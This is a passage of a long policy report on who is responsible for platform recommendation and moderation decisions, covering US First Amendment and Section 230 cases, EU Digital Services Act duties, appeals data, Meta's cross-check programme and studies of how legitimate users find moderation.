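Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticised Davila for protecting a company's choice to block a post but not its choice to recommend one. Calvert added in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026) that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. Davila answered that minors can still search for it, but that helps only if they know what to look for.

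Davila's argument is convincing on the cat example but less so on the goals that people set for the software. A newspaper that chose its stories only by expected sales would still have First Amendment rights. YouTube told the court that its software aims at viewers' long-term satisfaction, and a person chose that goal over alternatives such as total viewing time. The newspaper's editor differs from YouTube's software mainly in having read the stories, and Davila stressed that the algorithms work without any understanding of the content. That reason will weaken if recommendation software relies more on language models that analyse what a video is about, and the courts would then face Barrett's third example instead of her second.

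Kagan also described Facebook's main feed as personalised when she held that its curation was protected. Meta argued that this settled the matter. Davila answered that one moderation decision does not make an entire feed expressive, and that *Moody* had dealt only with moderation. According to the Harvard law journal JOLT Digest, other judges have used the footnote against platforms, including in cases that the District of Columbia brought against Meta and New York brought against TikTok.

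The order is preliminary, and Davila wrote that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional. The companies appealed, and in August Davila refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September they asked the appeals court to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

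### The Buffalo shooting cases

In May 2022 Payton Gendron, who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued many companies, arguing that the companies had designed their services to encourage compulsive use and promote extreme content.

In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed the lawsuits against Meta and other companies by three votes to two. The majority held that Section 230 and the First Amendment both protected the companies' recommendation algorithms. It acknowledged that this gave the companies a "heads I win, tails you lose" advantage, because Section 230 protects recommendations if they are part of publishing other people's material, and the First Amendment protects them if they are the companies'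 own speech.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal on November 23, 2026, by four votes to three, but mostly for other reasons. According to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, the unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion applied Section 230 to Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the plaintiffs had not specified any addictive features of those services. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the court ruled only on causation, finding that Gendron's decision to commit murder was "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" between the design of the platforms and the deaths.

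A footnote limits this second conclusion to cases where the features allegedly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs. A teenager who says a feed damaged their own health could still sue on a similar theory.

Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, joined the majority and wrote separately. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". But Gendron had planned the attack extensively, and she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content was the legal cause of a violent crime. She also doubted that the New York court's older test for Section 230, which asks whether a company was performing traditional editorial functions, could settle whether modern platforms perform such functions.

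Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit go forward. She noted that Gendron had called himself an online "addict" in his diary (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). She agreed that the claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan should fail because the plaintiffs had not alleged that those services were addictive. Four of the seven judges therefore found that the plaintiffs had properly pleaded harmful design, even though the companies won.

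### Can a company have the protection without the liability?

| Decision | Are recommendations the company's own expression? | Does Section 230 protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moody* (Supreme Court, 2024) | Curation under the company's own standards is; left open for feeds based only on users' behaviour | Not decided |
| *Anderson* (Third Circuit, 2024) | Yes | No |
| *M.P.* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Treated as a publisher's choice | Yes |
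| SB 976 order (California, August 2026) | No, if based on users' data | Not at issue |
| Buffalo cases (New York, November 2026) | Not decided | Not decided for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit |

The more a platform's employees decide what to promote, the more easily it can claim First Amendment protection under Barrett's reasoning, but the more easily an injured user can argue, as in *Anderson*, that the promotion was the company's own act. A platform that leaves more of these decisions to predictive algorithms looks less like a speaker. This weakens its case against laws such as SB 976 but strengthens its claim to be passing on other people's material.

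Meta's legal arguments are in tension. In August 2025, it defended the ruling in *M.P.* before the Supreme Court, including the holding that the claims treated it as the publisher of other people's content (Meta, 2025). Three months later it sued California, claiming in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that the Constitution protects its feeds.

Critics find it unfair that a company can call a feed its own speech when a state regulates it, then call it other people's speech when a parent sues. Newspapers have a constitutional right to make editorial choices, but they can also be sued for libel over readers' letters they print. A person harmed by an anonymous post may have nobody to sue but the platform, and a platform with broad immunity has less reason to prevent further harm.

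The companies' defenders reply that the two protections serve different purposes. The First Amendment stops the government from dictating what a company publishes, while in Section 230 Congress deliberately chose to spare online services the liability that newspapers bear. The statute doesn't require companies to be neutral, and Congress passed it so that services could edit. TechFreedom (2026), which filed a brief in the Buffalo cases, argued that companies don't forfeit either protection by using software to carry out their editorial judgments on a large scale. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned after *Anderson* that narrowing Section 230 would expose platforms to more liability and ultimately harm internet users, according to the law journal note *Anderson v. TikTok*.

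The defenders have the stronger argument under the current legal texts. A company can be both an editor and a conduit for other people's words, as the anthology shows. But that explains only why the law permits a company to be both, and Congress could change the law. The moral case for immunity is strong for posts a company merely stores, because liability would lead it to delete lawful ones. The case is weaker for a video that the company's software picked for a child.

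Losing Section 230 protection would lead to fewer damages awards against a company than either side sometimes suggests. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a federal appeals court reversed a jury's award to the family of a 14-year-old boy who died after trying a choking practice described in a magazine. The editors had read the article and chosen to print it, but the court found that it did not incite him to act and that the First Amendment protected it. A platform that counted as the speaker of every recommendation could rely on the same defence. Anderson's family can answer that a magazine doesn't single out a particular child, and that their complaint is about the targeting.

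A company could also end up with neither Section 230 nor First Amendment protection if one court held that its feed was the company's own conduct and another held that the feed expressed nothing. The law firm Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* observes that lawyers tend to assume that a platform that loses Section 230 for its recommendations gains First Amendment protection for them. Davila's order puts that assumption in doubt. The Third Circuit called TikTok's recommendations expressive and Davila did not, although both relied on *Moody*. Only the Supreme Court can settle the difference nationwide.

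Section 230 is also becoming less useful for avoiding trials. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and neighbouring states, ruled that the law offers a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta therefore couldn't appeal on Section 230 grounds before its social media trial.

### Europe: who is the editor?

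EU law deals with editing and liability in separate rules, so a platform can organise material extensively without becoming an editor.

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and video services, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection of programmes and their organisation in a schedule or catalogue. Netflix has editorial responsibility because its staff decide which films to offer. Under the directive, a video-sharing platform does not have it for users' videos, even though the platform determines how they are organised, including with algorithms that display, tag and sequence them. The directive still requires such platforms to protect children from harmful videos and everyone from incitement to violence or hatred.

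A creator who runs a regular channel as a business can be the editor in this sense. If the museum guide ran such a channel, the guide, not YouTube, would have editorial responsibility for the rifle clip. The distinction makes sense for what a platform stores, since almost anyone can upload. It fits a feed less well, because someone who watches only the For You feed sees a few dozen videos that TikTok's software has selected from an enormous supply, which feels to them much like watching a television channel.

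The directive also states that editorial responsibility does not necessarily imply legal liability. A platform's liability depends on whether it is acting as a host. Under what is now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's illegal item if it is unaware of the item and removes it promptly after finding out. The Court of Justice has held that a company loses this exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court gave the example of a marketplace that helps sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promotes those offers.

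The Court of Justice considered automated recommendations in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), after the music producer Frank Peterson complained that users had uploaded recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman to YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier complained about medical textbooks on a file-hosting service. The court held that YouTube did not gain specific knowledge of illegal videos merely by indexing uploads automatically, offering a search function and recommending videos that matched users' profiles or preferences. Scanning uploads for copyright violations did not make it an active host either. But an operator that took part in selecting illegal uploads, or knowingly promoted their sharing, would infringe copyright itself. The judgment applied older copyright rules, which the EU has since tightened for large sharing services, but its reasoning about hosts remains influential.

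The European test thus depends mainly on what the company knows, whereas Barrett asked what its people had chosen. A company keeps its exemption if its software recommends an illegal video without anyone noticing, but it can lose the exemption for that video if an employee watches it, recognises that it is illegal and leaves it up. A company might therefore conclude that it is safer not to have employees check videos.

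Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a European answer to the problem that *Prodigy* created, reduces this incentive. A company does not lose its exemption solely because it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, in good faith and diligently. But Article 7 protects only the search itself, so a reviewer who finds something illegal still gives the company knowledge of it. Article 7 also does not mention choosing what to promote, so a team like Medium's curators would have to rely on the general test for active hosts. The company would find it hard to claim that it did not know about a story the curators had read and boosted.

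It is also unclear what a company knows when a language model has read a post. A hash match shows that a file is on a list, but a language model can write a paragraph explaining why a post is probably a criminal threat, and the platform may store that explanation without anyone opening it. If such explanations never counted as knowledge, a company could replace its reviewers with a model and become less liable even as its understanding of its posts improved. If they always counted, every false alarm could create a legal risk, and companies would remove more lawful posts. It would be reasonable to count an explanation as knowledge only when the model is confident and the illegality is obvious.

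These rules apply to liability for illegal content in general, but the Russmedia judgment showed that data protection law can impose duties on a host despite them.

### Media outlets on platforms

The European Media Freedom Act covers the opposite case, in which a platform's filter acts against an item that a professional editor has already read. Article 18, in force since August 2025, applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must let media outlets declare that they are editorially independent, answer to a regulator or a recognised system of press self-regulation, and don't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A platform can question a declaration, and it must ask the national regulator if it reasonably doubts that the outlet is subject to such oversight.

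If a platform accepts the declaration, it must tell the outlet its reasons before it suspends an item or restricts its visibility for breaking the platform's rules. The outlet has 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis. The item stays up during that time, whereas an ordinary creator usually learns of a removal afterwards. The platform does not have to wait if it is acting against illegal content, protecting children or reducing certain serious risks under the Digital Services Act.

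The rationale for the privilege is that someone at the outlet has read the item and answers for it in court. Checking it with a filter adds less than it does for an anonymous upload, and a filter is likely to misjudge items such as a newspaper's report on a massacre. But false reports from a recognised outlet can also spread widely in 24 hours, and the outlet may meet every condition in the declaration and still be careless. The rule also favours organisations over individuals. A freelance war reporter who posts footage on her own account may check it as carefully as any newsroom, but she may not belong to a press council or have a regulator to name, in which case the platform can remove her video before hearing from her.

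## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how can it be put right?

Large platforms usually warn recognised news outlets in the EU before removing their work. Ordinary creators find out afterwards, if at all, and then need someone to explain the decision and someone to reverse it. These may be different people, and several others may have contributed to the mistake.

### Five people behind one removal

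Suppose a museum guide mentions in a video about a rifle what the gun cost in 1890. A platform's software misclassifies the video as an illegal weapons advertisement, and a reviewer who works for a contractor approves its removal. At least five people's choices led to the removal.

| Person | Choice | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | Banned showing a gun together with a price, with no exception for museums | That the rule covered harmless clips, if they had tried it on some |
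| Model builder | Trained the classifier on sales videos and very few history videos | How badly it did on history videos |
| Threshold-setter | Chose the score at which the software flags a clip | Roughly what share of flags are wrong |
| Reviewer | Approved the flag in 50 seconds | Only what those 50 seconds showed |
| Executive | Set the budget that left 50 seconds per clip | How many removals creators successfully appeal, and what slower review would cost |

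If any of the people involved had chosen differently, the clip might have stayed up, so each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the mistake. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

Software that learns from examples may cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and the makers of such software can't fully predict what it will do.

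In moderation this gap is narrower than it looks, because a company can easily measure how often its filter is wrong, even if nobody could have predicted that it would misclassify this particular clip. In the worked example earlier in this report, 45% of removals were mistaken even after one reviewer had checked every flag. An engineer who knows that figure and keeps the threshold has accepted about 2,000 wrongful removals a day, even without choosing whose posts are wrongly removed.

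Some failures are nobody's fault, such as a bug that careful testing missed. The guide should still get the clip back. A platform owes a remedy for its wrong decisions whether or not anyone there deserves blame, just as a shop that overcharges a customer by honest mistake owes the money back.

Blame for a failure often falls on the person closest to it, as it did on the captain of the USS John McCain. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its builders. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean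 that the valve had closed, when it was in fact stuck open. Many accounts of the accident nevertheless stressed the operators' errors.

Platforms can easily shift the blame for a wrong decision onto reviewers, because reviewers often work for another company. Replacing them with software doesn't solve this, because saying "the AI made a mistake" leaves out the people who chose to rely on it.

### Would it help to name the reviewer?

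Putting the reviewer's name on each decision, as judges sign their rulings, could make review more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, provides some evidence for this. It followed up their flight-task experiment, which showed how people defer to a computer aid. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by deferring to the aid.

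But those participants could act on their extra care by checking other instruments, while a reviewer with 50 seconds has little to check. Fear of blame might even make reviewers defer more to the software, since someone who wrongly overrules it stands out, while someone who wrongly agrees with it is not alone in the mistake. Naming reviewers could also let angry users track them down, and it would tell the creator nothing about the rule or the threshold.

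Holding reviewers accountable inside the company, and giving them enough time to do the job, would keep most of the benefit of naming them on the notice. The creator needs a record of which rule applied, the software's score, the threshold and how long a person looked. X already logs a good deal about individual accounts in its Guano notes, and the Dutch appeal court let it leave out its employees' names. If the notice names anyone, it should be a manager who can change the rule or the threshold. Ofcom's codes already ask services to name a person who answers to senior management for the service's duties on illegal content.

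### What EU law gives the creator

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a first decision may be fully automated, so a platform can remove the guide's clip before any person sees it. Vargas Penagos explains that the Act requires safeguards for automated moderation but brings people in only when the creator complains.

Even before a decision goes wrong, Article 14 requires a platform's terms to explain how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review. Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. The report must describe the company's automated tools, estimate their accuracy and error rate, and give the number of complaints received and decisions reversed. Very small companies are exempt from reporting.

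When the platform removes or demotes the clip, Article 17 entitles the guide to a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the platform relied on, whether software detected the item or made the decision, and how to object. The duty covers reduced distribution and lost earnings as well as removal. X breached this duty when it restricted Danny Mekić's account without telling him.

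Online platforms, other than small ones, must also send each statement to a public database run by the European Commission, under Article 24(5). *The DSA Transparency Database* (2025), by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, counted 353 million entries from eight social media companies in the database's first 100 days. It found that many entries were inconsistent and that X's were the worst. The entries also leave out the posts, so an outsider can count removals by type but can't judge whether a given one was right.

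The guide then has six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, under Article 20. Someone who reported a post can use the same system if the platform left it up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. It doesn't specify how long staff must spend on a complaint or whether they must see every one. A platform could comply by having one specialist read the guide's explanation, and it might argue that having a team supervise a language model is also enough. Griffin and Stallman read the article as calling for the systematic expert oversight they favour. Under that reading, the platform could decide the guide's complaint without anyone reading it.

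EU law requires more for copyright and terrorist content. Under the Copyright Directive, creators can demand human review when a platform blocks an upload over copyright. The regulation on terrorist content requires safeguards, particularly human oversight and verification, when companies use technical tools to find it. The regulation also gives platforms one hour to remove an item after an official order, which leaves little time for careful reading.

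If the complaint fails, the guide can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the body's decision. A court's ruling is binding, and Article 54 allows users to claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act. Few people will probably find going to court worth the trouble, since Mekić was awarded only $1.87.

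### A score can be a decision

Data protection law offers a separate route, since Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies could once easily answer a claim under this article by saying that a person had made the final decision.

A German lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depended heavily on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

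The same reasoning could apply to the guide's clip. If reviewers approve nearly every flag within seconds, the filter's score plays the determining role, and the reviewer's click doesn't make the decision a human one. Vargas Penagos argues that Article 22 covers moderation, including outsourced moderation, because removing a post or closing an account affects a user's rights under a contract.

But this doesn't give every creator a human decision. Article 22 allows automated decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, and Vargas Penagos reads the Digital Services Act as that kind of law. On his reading, the creator's protection is again the right to complain. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. A post about someone's own breast cancer could count as sensitive data, and a platform could then leave the decision to software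 only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

### Using delay to tell who decided

A statement of reasons can show whether software made a decision, but only if the company reports this honestly. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found a way for outsiders to check this. Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes a log of the labels its moderation service attaches to posts. Depending on the label and the viewer's settings, the app hides the post, covers it with a warning or only shows the label.

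The log doesn't record who applied a label, so the researchers measured the time between a post and its label for 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025. They reasoned that a service labelling huge numbers of posts within seconds must be using software, while a delay of hours or days suggests a person was involved. They also judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves, about 111 for each of nine labels.

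| Label | Median delay | Labelled posts the researchers also judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 51% |

Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the last three labels. Labels for sexual art, such as erotic cartoons, seemed to contradict the method because they took a median of almost 11 days, yet the company's 2025 report put the share applied by hand at zero. An earlier report explains that Bluesky mostly used this label when artists appealed because software had mistaken their drawings for something else.

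About 94% of the labels were of types the researchers classed as mainly automated. TikTok reports a similar figure of more than 97% for its removals, although the two figures measure different things.

The delay before a post is labeled is a weak guide to how much thought a person gave it. Bluesky's takedown label had a median delay of 8.5 hours, and half of these labels came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post. About 210,000 posts had this label, but removing duplicates left 31,000. The labels therefore look more like a few decisions applied to many copies than 210,000 separate readings. A slow label may also mean that a post waited 13 days for a review that took 10 seconds.

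Nearly all of the rude posts were replies, and the researchers judged them without the rest of the conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen. Rudeness is also harder to define than nudity. The low agreement on rude posts therefore doesn't show that people moderate worse than software.

The researchers also judged 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of them, all with automated labels. Human reviewers mostly see what users report, so they may never see a threat that nobody reports. The person who received that threat has no statement of reasons to object to, because there was no decision.

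### Do reasons need a person?

Telling people why their posts were removed seems to do some good, even when a bot does it. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert used statistical models to study 32 million Reddit posts. Some communities explain removals and others don't, and people who had received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

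Moderators in the study chose whom to write to, so it wasn't an experiment, and communities that explain removals may be better run in other ways. Fewer later removals show that people learned to follow the rules, not that the first removal was right. For example, a creator who receives a clear explanation of a bad decision may stop posting about museums.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), by the same three researchers and Darren Scott Appling, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

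These results weaken the claim that only people can give useful reasons. A bot can tell the guide that the clip broke the rule on gun prices. But if the decision was wrong, the bot can't give a good reason for it, and the guide still needs someone with the power to reverse it.

### Appeals in numbers

The best-known outside dispute body is Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, which Ireland's media regulator has certified. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Google Maps. According to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), it received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. When it could review the item, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report. The two reports overlap by six months, so the rate in the newest cases must have been above 74%, unless the Centre has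 since revised its figures.

Most users never get that far. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) breaks down the earlier report, which covered the year to March 2026. The Centre made more than 10,000 decisions but saw the item in fewer than 3,000 cases, because the platforms didn't supply the rest, and the user wins by default when the item is missing. Users therefore won nearly nine in ten cases, but the Centre had looked at the item and disagreed with the platform in fewer than two in ten.

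Suspended accounts are the most common complaint. Meta supplied the material the Centre needed in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. In the few account cases the Centre could examine, it sided with the user only about a third of the time, though the platforms may have supplied files where their case was strongest. Google supplied an even smaller share than Meta, two of more than 850 items the Centre requested in the year to September 2026.

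A user who wins a dispute often sees no change. Civil society groups had brought the cases behind more than 1,000 of the Centre's hate speech decisions, and Glismann reports that the Centre knew of only a handful that a platform had carried out. If a user wins by default and the company ignores the decision, the user has only a written ruling.

### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

The 74% covers only disputes that users brought and the Centre could examine, so it does not show that platforms get three decisions in four wrong. It also combines wrongful removals with wrongful decisions to leave content up. In the earlier report, the Centre found that platforms had wrongly removed 52% of the removed items it examined, and wrongly left up 63% of those that users wanted removed. Scam reports may have pushed up the newer figure. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media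 platforms failing to remove fraud* gives a rate of 86% for more than 1,000 suspected scams that platforms had left online.

Who complains can make a large difference. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 (10%) of them wrongly, and whoever hears the appeals never makes a mistake.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of those wrongly removed, 1% of the rest | 290 | 200 | 69% |
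| 5% of everyone | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 2% of those wrongly removed, 5% of the rest | 470 | 20 | 4% |

The case in the last row is plausible. Spammers may appeal routinely, while a newcomer whose first post disappears may give up. A platform could lower its reversal rate by making appeals more tiring for honest people, and its annual report would look better. In practice, appeal reviewers also make mistakes, and if similar software judges both the post and the appeal, it may make the same error twice.

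Bluesky's data allow a rough comparison of wrong labels with reversals. The researchers sampled each of nine labels equally, although porn accounts for most labels in practice. If their judgments are weighted by how common each label is, about 95% of labels were right and about 490,000 were wrong. Bluesky reversed about 207,000, so more than half of the mistakes would have stood even if every reversal corrected one. The estimate depends heavily on the 111 porn posts in the sample, all of which the researchers considered correctly labelled. If 1% of porn labels were wrong, there would be another 74,000 mistakes.

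Bluesky could also be slow to reverse wrong labels. The median time from post to reversal was 21 hours for self-harm labels. For spam labels, which software applies in about two seconds, it was more than six weeks, by which time hardly anyone is still reading the conversation.

A random sample of all decisions, checked by people who don't know what the platform decided, would measure error much better than appeals do. The sample should include posts that the platform left alone. Appeals would still help correct individual mistakes and find kinds of error that nobody had thought to sample.

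### Meta's appeal form

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't add an explanation or evidence to an appeal. Commission officials said at the time that they had hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

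On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Appeals will include a text box and allow up to three files. Reaching the form to report an illegal post will take two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

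The Commission accepted the promises and ended this part of the case without a fine. It told the news site netzpolitik.org that closing the case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting. No case about Meta's moderation or appeals remains open, though the Commission can start a new one (Ströbele Romero, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026). Other parts of the investigation continue. On December 3 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

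The text box is an improvement because the guide can write that the rifle has been in a glass case since 1950 and attach the museum's catalogue entry, but somebody has to read the submission. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what part software will play, and to set deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. She told Ströbele Romero that account holders describe their efforts to get redress under the Digital Services Act as largely fruitless. Her question about who checks the evidence has legal weight, because a company that let software alone read the files and reject the appeal would break Article 20(6) of the Act.

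### Cross-check and the Oversight Board

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook had a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by certain users extra review before the company acted on them. These users got that review without having to appeal. In 2020 the programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts, including those of celebrities, politicians, journalists and business partners.

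The case became a test for the Oversight Board. Meta set up the Board, which began taking cases in 2020, and pays for it through a trust. Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the Board to review a decision, but it takes only a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of cases submitted each year. Vargas Penagos compares this selection process to a supreme court's. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts but not its policy advice. In September 2021 Meta asked the Board to review cross-check. The Board accepted in October and complained that Meta hadn't been fully forthcoming about the programme.

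Meta had presented cross-check as a way to avoid mistakes on important speech, but in December 2022 the Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more directly to serve the company's business interests. Meta took more than five days on average to decide about a post from a protected account. The post stayed up during that time, even if a first check had found that it broke the rules. Posts attract many of their views in their first days. The Board also criticised Meta for failing to track whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions.

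In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. Tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down. The company told the Oversight Board that the normal penalty would have been to disable his account, but it had only removed the post.

There is a reasonable argument for giving some posts extra review. Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, and wrongly removing a president's statement or a newspaper's report does more damage than wrongly removing a holiday photo. In the worked example, requiring two reviewers to agree cut wrongful removals by 90%. If a company can't afford a second reviewer for everyone's posts, it makes sense to use one where mistakes do the most damage.

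But a large audience increases the harm from both kinds of mistake, because more people miss a popular post that Meta wrongly removes and more people see a harmful one that it wrongly leaves up. Under the earlier calculation of expected loss, multiplying both losses by ten justifies sending many more of these posts to a person and reviewing them sooner. It does not justify leaving a post online for five days after a first reviewer has found a serious violation.

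Commercial value is even harder to defend as a reason for extra review. A company may answer its best customers' calls first, but Facebook's rules are supposed to apply to everyone. A war reporter without a press card may need a second reviewer more than a film star does, because she has no agent to call Meta and violence filters tend to misjudge footage like hers. The Board asked Meta to give priority to people whose speech matters for human rights, and to keep them separate from accounts it protects for business reasons. It also recommended hiding posts with severe violations while they await further review.

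The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Meta promised to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, rejected five, and was still assessing one. Some ordinary users have since received extra checks too. In January 2025 Meta said it would more often require several reviewers to agree before removing a post, and that it had begun using language models for a second opinion. Because a second opinion from software costs so little, a company would have less excuse for reserving it for famous users.

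The Oversight Board wanted Meta to visibly label the state officials, political candidates and business partners on its list of specially protected accounts. Meta refused, arguing that public labels could make the accounts targets. Without a label, a user who reports a famous person's post and sees it stay up can't tell whether Meta has judged it harmless or put it in a slower review queue.

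## Should someone other than the company hold editorial power?

Meta could refuse to label its specially protected accounts because the Oversight Board can only advise it on policy. Meta writes the rules, applies them and decides which criticism to act on. Most platforms don't have an advisory board. Whether a company should have all this power depends on what entitles anyone to decide what other people see.

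### Four grounds for editorial power

Expertise is one possible reason to give people outside the company editorial power. A doctor can judge better than most users whether a claim about vaccines is false. But knowing medicine doesn't settle how much nudity a cancer campaign may show, or when an insult to a politician goes too far.

Fair procedure also gives creators a reason to accept a decision against them, if the rules were published and the case was heard by someone with no stake in the result. But if the rules are bad, a fair hearing doesn't improve them.

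Governments also claim the consent of the governed, because citizens can vote them out. Facebook tried something similar from 2009, when it let users vote on changes to its terms, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people voted and 88% of them opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing the votes. Turnout was far below the threshold of around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead.

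Finally, people may accept power they can easily escape. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation with staying and complaining. A newspaper reader who dislikes the editor can buy another paper, but a creator who leaves a platform usually loses their followers, so the threat of leaving puts little pressure on the company.

### Whom users trust to decide

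Political theorists distinguish between whether power is justified and whether people accept it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) measured acceptance, or perceived legitimacy. They showed 93 American Facebook users real, divisive posts, such as possible hate speech and misinformation. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, one each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. Participants rated each decision-maker on five questions, including whether it was trustworthy and impartial, for a total score between 5 and 25. Finally, they named the most and least trustworthy and impartial of the four.

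| Decision-maker | Score compared with the average of the four | Named most trustworthy | Named most impartial | Named least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.1 | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Paid contractor | +0.1 | 14% | 9% | 46% |
| Jury of users | −0.6 | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | −0.7 | 30% | 51% | 13% |

Expert panels scored significantly higher than juries and algorithms, but not significantly higher than contractors. The researchers had expected juries to do best because they are independent and democratic, but many participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions. Half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but a third considered it the least trustworthy, often because it couldn't understand context.

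Agreeing with the decision mattered much more than who made it. Agreement could change the score by about 7.4 points, while the gap between expert panels and algorithms was 1.8 points. The researchers assigned the outcomes at random, so the expert panel's decisions were no better than the jury's, and participants were responding to the idea of experts.

The participants were also bystanders. Someone who has just lost a post may care more about getting a hearing.

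In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of possible panels for judging whether posts were harmfully misleading. Respondents were told to suppose that the panel had made a decision they disagreed with. On a seven-point scale, three experts in the subject scored 4.17 and three randomly chosen social media users about 3.15. The head of the company scored about 2.8, no higher than deciding by coin flip.

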